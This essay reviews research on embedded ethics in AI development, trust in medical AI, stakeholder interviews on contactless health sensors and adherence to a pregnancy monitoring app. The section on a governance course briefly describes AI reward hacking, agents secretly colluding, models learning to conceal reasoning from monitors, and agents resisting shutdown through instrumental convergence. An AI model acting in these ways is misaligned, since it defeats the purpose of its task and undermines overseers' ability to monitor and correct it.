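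Bleher and Braun include affects and emotions because they can reveal hazards and experiences of disregard that a team would otherwise miss. Teams already rely on intuitions, but Bleher and Braun cite research suggesting that it is mostly white men's intuitions that count. As in their 2022 paper, they want the people affected to participate more, though they note that participation always leaves somebody out. They also admit that it is unclear what moral conclusions follow from describing how people feel. On the ward, for example, one patient might feel watched, a daughter might be relieved, and a nurse might fear that managers will use the sensor's log against her.

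The dimension of justifications requires the team to give reasons for its principles and for ranking one above another. The reasons depend on the setting. A team that bases its approach on human rights might cite patients' well-being in medicine, but protection from discrimination when software makes legal decisions. If the team puts safety before privacy at night, it has to explain why and say whether the same reasons apply to a patient who is only slightly unsteady.

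Governance covers law, softer rules, political debate and who has the power to change things. The team would ask what data protection law requires, whether the staff council has to agree, and who may switch the sensor off. Bleher and Braun argue that moving from governance based on individual rights to governance based on levels of risk affects how far regulators can consider the needs of people with incapacities. This matters in practice on a ward with many dementia patients.

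Working through all three dimensions would help the team understand its problem much better, but the team still wouldn't know whether to switch the sensor on for a patient who can't consent. Two careful teams could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions, and Bleher and Braun criticize embedded ethics for the same weakness. They ask for reasons for ranking competing principles but don't provide a ranking. Their concern for vulnerability doesn't provide one either, because the patient is vulnerable both to falls and to surveillance.

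They could fairly answer that the framework is for examining approaches to ethics, not for deciding cases. They call it a "reflective tool" and do not claim that its three dimensions are sufficient. Doing without a decision procedure also has some merit. Herzog and Blank, in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise demands for clear, actionable rules or for outsourced advice from ethics "experts", which they think can turn ethics into another form of technical implementation.

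The lack of any trial is harder to excuse. Bleher and Braun don't report trying the framework with engineers, and they don't use a case, though either of the projects that funded the paper, SMART Start and EmpkinS, could have supplied one.

### Replies from embedded ethics

Proponents of embedded ethics don't seem to have answered the criticism directly. The closest thing to a reply is *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024), which mentions the 2023 paper once, in a list of other approaches, without discussing its objections. It describes nine methods that the team found useful in seven health projects since 2019, when they piloted the approach at the Technical University of Munich.

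McLennan and colleagues had already written in January 2022 that embedded ethicists should state which ethical theory they rely on and justify it in terms of the project's goals. Bleher and Braun cite that article, so their complaint that ethical judgments "remain without justification" is too strong. But the ethicist still chooses the theory, so two ethicists could follow the rule and disagree.

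Willem and colleagues describe methods that make the ethicist's own judgment less decisive, including interviews with affected groups, focus groups, observation of the developers at work, and tests for bias. In one project, researchers tested software for finding anomalies in chest X-rays and found that the gap in performance between men and women was larger among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. In another, nursing students suggested ways of using care robots that the research team had not thought of. An ethicist working alone could easily have missed both points. For weighing recommendations, Willem and colleagues suggest wide reflective equilibrium, which Bleher and Braun also drew on for their comparison.

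Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, added a check by project colleagues. They are ethicists embedded in 4D PICTURE, a European project on decision tools for patients with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma. They drew up a list of ethical themes for each part of the project, revised it with the researchers and presented it to the whole consortium in 2023, partly to find out whether anything was missing. The final list has 13 challenges, including how to establish the position of the embedded ethicist. This procedure can correct one person's blind spots, but it is less likely to correct those that everyone in the project shares.

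The replies on power are weaker. McLennan and colleagues admit that ethicists will sometimes face extreme differences in power, and mention Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. They think regulation or certification may sometimes be necessary, but they don't want embedded ethicists to govern development themselves, because that would get in the way of open conversation. Willem and colleagues recommend a clear role for the ethicist and at least one full-time post. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither would let the ethicist stop a harmful project.

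They also draw their evidence from research consortia, where commercial pressure is probably lower than in a company, and judge the usefulness of their own methods without comparing these projects with others that had no ethicist. The objection about personal judgment has weakened somewhat since 2023, but the objection about power has not.

### A course on AI governance

Teaching engineers some ethics is another way to narrow the gap, since they then depend less on a visiting ethicist. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts et al., 2025) proposes a 17-week university course that combines technical foundations, law and ethics. Hannah Bleher is the third of the paper's seven authors, and Johannes Bleher of the University of Hohenheim is the second.

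They complain that engineering students learn to build AI, law students to regulate it and social science students to assess its effects, with little contact between them. In their chapter on ethics, they adapt the three approaches from the 2023 paper to teaching and find similar faults. For example, Harvard, Stanford and Toronto embed ethics modules in computer science courses, which makes ethics more relevant to students but depends heavily on the instructor's knowledge of it.

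The course also has a unit on how AI systems fail. Weuts and colleagues compare AI to an agent who follows instructions to the letter instead of serving the interests of the person who gave them, which economists know as a principal–agent problem. They distinguish five kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The data give a skewed picture of the world | Amazon's recruitment tool learned from mostly male data to penalise women |
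| Specification | The stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one, or the model learns a misleading pattern | A model linked asthma with lower mortality from pneumonia, because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively |
| Generalization | The system behaves badly in conditions that its training didn't cover | A self-driving car knows only sunshine and meets snow |
| Interaction | People misunderstand, overtrust or misuse the system | Users stop checking software that is usually right |
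| Governance | Oversight breaks down, or systems find ways around it | AI agents secretly collude |

The two cases in Bleher and Braun's 2022 paper fit this scheme quite well. The clinician's decision to follow the digital tumor board against her own judgment is an interaction failure, and the biased historical data are a representation failure.

Within this body of work, the unit also comes closest to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of its topics is reward hacking. A goal such as a patient's health is hard to express mathematically, so developers reward a system for something measurable that usually accompanies it. A capable system may then score well in ways that defeat the purpose. If the team on the imaginary ward rewarded its software only for avoiding false alarms, the software could get a perfect score by never raising an alarm.

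In discussing governance, Weuts and colleagues return to reward hacking and cite research by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that reading a model's written reasoning can expose misbehaviour that doesn't show in its final answers. Weuts and colleagues add that relying too much on such monitoring may lead models to conceal their reasoning. This is slightly imprecise, because the concealment in Baker's experiments came from training models against the monitor, not from monitoring alone.

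Their other alignment topic is instrumental convergence, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Agents with very different final goals may all seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources, even without malice, because both help with almost any goal. They discuss this in only one paragraph and don't consider objections or safeguards. Weuts and colleagues class it as a failure of generalization, which is odd, since an agent that resists being switched off to finish its task may have understood its situation perfectly well. It would fit better under specification or governance. The paper doesn't link these passages to Hannah Bleher in particular, and her own papers with Braun don't deal with either topic.

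Weuts and colleagues propose a curriculum but report no test of it. They say that the field lacks robust evidence on which teaching methods work, and they leave measuring what students learn to future work. Such a test should examine whether the timetable is realistic. The plan allows three weeks for the technical foundations, from symbolic AI to large language models, and two for law and regulation in the EU, China and elsewhere. A law student with no background in programming might struggle to follow the first part, and an engineer the second.

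## Trust in medical AI and what patients and clinicians say about it

Doctors and patients may not want to use an AI system even when its engineers have followed every ethical guideline. Debates about this often centre on trust. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed, made trustworthy AI its goal. The EU's guidelines of April 2019 define this as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. A program that warns of sepsis, for example, would have to comply with data protection law, treat different groups of patients fairly and cope with a missing blood result.

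Braun, Bleher and Hummel (2021) argue in *A Leap of Faith* that both supporters and critics of trustworthy AI have a flawed picture of trust. In their view, people grant trust through leaps of faith, so it remains precarious and fragile, and no formula can reliably produce it. They don't want to treat trust merely as a way to speed up society's acceptance of AI. They also defend distrust, because it enables people to do without a technology, limit its power and exercise meaningful control over it.

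The idea that trust involves a leap is partly right, because a patient who has had bad experiences with hospitals may refuse a program even when the hospital has published excellent test results for it. But the idea doesn't by itself distinguish a sensible leap from a reckless one, and a hospital needs to know the difference before it uses a program on patients.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

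Acceptance is the weakest of the three attitudes. A patient may accept a radar sensor above her bed only because no other bed is free, without believing that it works. If she relies on the sensor, she expects it to work. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. People who rely on a car are annoyed when it doesn't start, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. A patient who learns that her doctor prescribed a drug to please its manufacturer has good reason to feel betrayed, because she trusted the doctor to act in her interest.

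Some philosophers conclude that nobody can trust AI. Mark Ryan argues that software has no motives and can't bear moral responsibility, so people can only rely on it, and policymakers should replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it. Joanna Bryson also thinks talk of trusting AI is harmful, because it helps companies blame their software for their own mistakes.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues have proposed a more modest idea of trust. They use "simple trust" to mean a readiness to rely on a program without monitoring it. For example, a doctor checks a new program's recommendations at first, then stops after enough good results. Durán and Pozzi question whether this differs from reliance, since people rely on many things they don't monitor. Their objection seems right, but the proposal is still useful to a hospital because it ties trust to a track record that someone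 can inspect.

The proposal also helps show how distrust can be useful. In the surgery case from Bleher and Braun's 2022 paper, the clinician set aside their doubts because the digital tumor board had a perfect record, and a little more distrust of the board might have protected the patient.

*Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* cites research suggesting that people can trust and distrust the same thing in different respects, and that some vigilance helps keep institutions in check. People don't have to choose between trusting a system completely and rejecting it. For example, a nurse might act on every sepsis warning but never take the absence of a warning as proof that a patient is well.

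Durán and Pozzi define distrust more narrowly, as an attitude that includes moral criticism. Someone who has never heard of a program lacks trust in it but doesn't distrust it. On this definition, some of the benefits that Braun and colleagues attribute to distrust require only caution. A hospital can audit a program it has no reason to suspect, and a patient can turn down an app because she doesn't need it.

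### Interviews about contactless sensors

In their 2023 framework, Bleher and Braun ask people who work on AI ethics to consider how those affected by a technology feel about it. Hille, Bleher and colleagues did this for contactless sensors that use AI to analyse their data, the kind of technology that EmpkinS develops. They interviewed 104 people between August 2022 and April 2023 for *Exploring Attitudes Toward AI-Based Contactless Sensors in Health Among Five Stakeholder Groups* (2026).

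The participants were 20 to 87 years old, and all but seven lived in Germany. They assigned themselves to one of five groups. The interviews lasted between 23 and 58 minutes, and most took place online. The interviewers asked about the technology in general and discussed two examples, stress monitoring and palliative care.

Bleher, Eva Maria Hille and David Samhammer conducted the interviews. Hille, Lorenz Garbe and Carla Spielmann coded the transcripts. Two coders worked through every interview and sorted what people said into feelings, thoughts and behavior. Bleher also contributed to the analysis and the first draft.

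| Group | Participants | Feelings that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22 | Hope for better treatment, fear of misuse |
| Healthcare professionals | 23 | Hope for better care, fear of replacement, often torn |
| Researchers | 25 | Few strong feelings in either direction |
| Political stakeholders | 8 | Clear hopes, along with worries about individuals and society |
| General public | 26 | Curiosity, worry about uses outside healthcare |

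All five groups were fairly open to the sensors. People who were enthusiastic about one use could still be afraid of another, and several were ambivalent about the technology as a whole. One healthcare professional said, "I'm afraid this will eventually replace me". A political stakeholder spoke of "two hearts beating in my chest", because once data had been collected for one good purpose, people might be tempted to use it for another. Patients had hopes and fears too, but they didn't describe themselves as torn. Many said their answer would depend on the situation.

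Hille and colleagues noticed that participants with more knowledge and experience reacted less emotionally, and that those who had had good experiences with technology were more open to the sensors. They write that experience "correlated" with weaker emotional reactions, but this describes the coded interviews and is not a statistical result. A simpler explanation for some of this is that many of the researchers interviewed study or build such devices for a living, and people tend to discuss their own work in a professional tone.

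### Touch, surveillance and sensors that nobody notices

Hille and colleagues found three tensions in the interviews, one of which is about touch. All the groups saw that contactless monitoring could spare people unwanted intimate contact, which keeps some of them from going to the doctor. A researcher suggested that anyone who had spent two weeks wired up in intensive care would ask for it immediately. But many participants, especially healthcare professionals, thought of touch as part of good medicine. A hand on the arm can calm a frightened patient, and some people feel that a doctor who hasn't touched them hasn't examined them properly.

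Another tension is between protection and surveillance. A radar sensor can monitor a hospital patient with dementia without restricting their movement, but outside the hospital it could also help an employer measure stress or a stalker follow someone. The participants were much more comfortable with monitoring in hospitals and doctors' practices than elsewhere. One member of the public worried that health insurance might come to depend on people's lifestyles, which would undermine the principle of solidarity in Germany's public system. Hille and colleagues point out that the devices are portable, so they can easily move from medical to everyday use. A patient's consent to a sensor in hospital therefore does not cover using the same device in her bedroom.

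The remaining disagreement is about unobtrusive sensors. Some researchers liked them because people move differently with equipment attached, and because blood pressure can rise at the sight of a doctor. Other researchers and healthcare professionals objected that people can't control a measurement they don't notice. All five groups thought patients should know when a sensor is measuring them, and Hille and colleagues recommend visible interfaces. A light that comes on during recording would be a simple solution, though it might bring back some of the self-consciousness those researchers who favored unobtrusive sensors hoped to avoid.

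This is probably the most useful part of the study for engineers. The interviews give good reasons to treat "contactless" and "unobtrusive" as trade-offs, though a team could easily list them as plain advantages in a grant application.

### Six values and the place of trust

Hille and colleagues also identified six values in the interviews: trust, legal certainty, sociality, autonomy, individuality and usefulness. Legal certainty covers the approval of new devices and the safe storage of data, and sociality means human contact and care. Autonomy includes the freedom not to know something about one's own health, which is harder to protect when a sensor measures continuously. Individuality mattered to a patient who feared becoming just another body to the software: "Oops, I'm no longer an individual here". Participants judged usefulness partly by their own health and partly by the benefit to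 medical research.

The groups meant different things by trust. Healthcare professionals wanted scientific evidence, explanations and proof that a device is usable. In Durán and Pozzi's terms, most of these are grounds for reliance. Some patients were willing to make what Hille and colleagues call a "leap of faith", because they hoped for better care or regarded AI as objective. This fits the 2021 essay quite well, but it also shows a danger, since a patient who trusts AI because she thinks it is objective is mistaken if the software learned from biased records.

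Other participants trusted the doctor more than the device. One patient thought trust in the sensors would come from an existing relationship with a doctor, and a member of the public was confident that a doctor could interpret whatever the AI produced. These two participants seem to have meant something similar to Margit Sutrop's view that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi, who also discuss her position, object that developers can't always foresee what a system that goes on learning will do, and a doctor is even less able to.

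### Limits of the interviews

The study has several weaknesses, and Hille and colleagues acknowledge most of them. They wanted at least 20 people in each group but found only eight political stakeholders, so their remarks about that group have little evidence behind them. About 63% of all participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, a far higher share than in the German population. Few had experience of contactless measurement in medicine, and only researchers could describe AI-based sensors in detail. Participants often asked which devices counted as contactless. Many of the answers are therefore first reactions to an idea and might change if participants used a real sensor.

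Hille and colleagues also chose their examples so that talk of monitoring wouldn't make people anxious at the start of the interview. This was considerate, but it may have made participants sound more open than they otherwise would have. Because the researchers don't report how many people held each view, a finding about "all stakeholder groups" could rest on a few people in each. Readers can at least check the quotations on SENSAI, a public website that sorts them by topic and group.

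The recommendations are less convincing than the findings. Hille and colleagues suggest that clear information and a chance to try the sensors could reduce rejection. They may be right, but they didn't test this, and they also report that acceptance depends more on broad attitudes than on technical knowledge. It is also a little strange that the paper treats rejection mainly as a problem, since two of its authors, Bleher and Braun, had defended distrust five years earlier. Someone can understand the technology and still not want an employer to measure their stress. Hille and colleagues do take that worry seriously, and call for strong regulation against misuse.

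### How women used a pregnancy app

Bleher co-authored two SMART Start studies that provide some evidence on whether people can operate a device and whether they will keep using it. People's attitudes to a device don't show either. She probably contributed to the design of the app, which ethicists worked on with doctors and computer scientists.

In *Usability and Perception of a Wearable-Integrated Digital Maternity Record App in Germany* (2023), Nissen, Perez and colleagues had 11 women who had already given birth test a prototype in December 2021 and January 2022. Because of the pandemic, the women took part over Zoom, controlling a phone from their own computers and thinking aloud as they worked through ten tasks. In a questionnaire, they gave the app an average usability score of 79 out of 100, well above the usual level. But only two of them managed to create an account and log in without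 a failed step, and only five found a heart rate value. Nissen and colleagues attribute the login problem to their own instructions. The women had trouble with the heart rate task because the options for displaying the data were in a sliding bar that they didn't find obvious. The questionnaire alone would not have shown how serious these problems were.

Five of the 11 women said they would use a wearable device in pregnancy only if their doctor required it, and two wouldn't use one at all, but ten were willing to share their data for research. They disagreed about whether an app should show them all their readings or leave the interpretation to a doctor. The group was very small and unusual, with six PhD holders, so the proportions mean little. But the importance of the doctor's advice matches what some participants told Hille and colleagues.

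*Adherence to digital pregnancy care* (Jaeger, Nissen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the main study, which was much larger, with 528 pregnant women who joined between January 2022 and January 2024. Of these, 260 enrolled through the university hospital in Erlangen, and the rest signed up through the app. Women at the hospital could also choose equipment to use at home, and 150 did. Nearly all took both kits, one with a scale, a blood pressure cuff and urine test strips, and the other with a smartwatch and a sleep sensor for the mattress. The study had no control group, and everyone continued with their normal antenatal appointments.

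| Measurement | What the women were asked to do | Weeks in which they fully kept to the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Once a week | 42.0% |
| Sleep | Every night | 24.7% |
| Urine test | Once a week | 14.7% |
| Blood pressure | Morning and evening, two days a week | 12.4% |

Weighing and the urine test were both due once a week, so the difference between them probably has a lot to do with effort. Stepping on a scale takes a few seconds, while the urine test involved a strip, a reference card and several photographs. The low figure for blood pressure is the most worrying, since a rise can be an early sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But a week with three of the four readings counted as a failure, so the figure doesn't mean that the women hardly ever measured it.

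Many participants left almost immediately. 31% never completed the entry questionnaire, and only 53 women, or 10%, completed all the planned questionnaire visits. Women with equipment stayed active for a median of 167 days, compared with zero days in the two groups without it. Jaeger and colleagues write that the 528 participants took part for 25 weeks on average, which can't be right for the whole sample and is close to the figure for women with equipment. The difference between the groups doesn't prove that the equipment kept women in the study, because those who chose it were probably keener from the start and also had access to more of the app.

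Jaeger and colleagues conclude that pregnant women are generally willing and able to monitor themselves at home, which is a rather generous reading of their results. A motivated minority did so for months, and most of that minority skipped the more tedious measurements. Circumstances seem to matter too. The typical woman with no children at home kept to the weight schedule in 51% of weeks, compared with 21% for women who already had a child. The gap was similar between women with more and less schooling. Jaeger and colleagues made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, home monitoring may work best for women with more time and education, who are not necessarily the ones who need it most.

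None of this shows whether the women trusted the app. Jaeger and colleagues didn't follow up with the women who left, who may have distrusted it, been too tired or forgotten about it. Skipping a measurement was also reasonable, because a doctor or midwife would take the same reading at the next appointment. Jaeger and colleagues suggest testing whether women would measure more regularly if home readings replaced part of their normal care. That would also be a better test of trust, because the women would then depend on the system.

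Jaeger and colleagues also recommend more help at enrolment, a larger role for women's own gynecologists, and a lighter schedule for low-risk pregnancies. They suggest adding a traffic-light system to the app, which displayed readings without indicating whether they were normal. They also propose a tick to confirm that data had been transferred, because some women didn't know whether theirs had reached the study center or their doctors. They hope the tick would increase trust.

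The tick could do harm if a clinic added it before anyone routinely checked the readings. Clinicians didn't routinely review them during the study, so a woman with high blood pressure might see the tick and assume someone had checked her results. She would then trust the system more without having a better reason to. Jaeger and colleagues also call for an interface for caregivers and clear rules on what happens after a critical reading. A clinic would need both before adding the tick.
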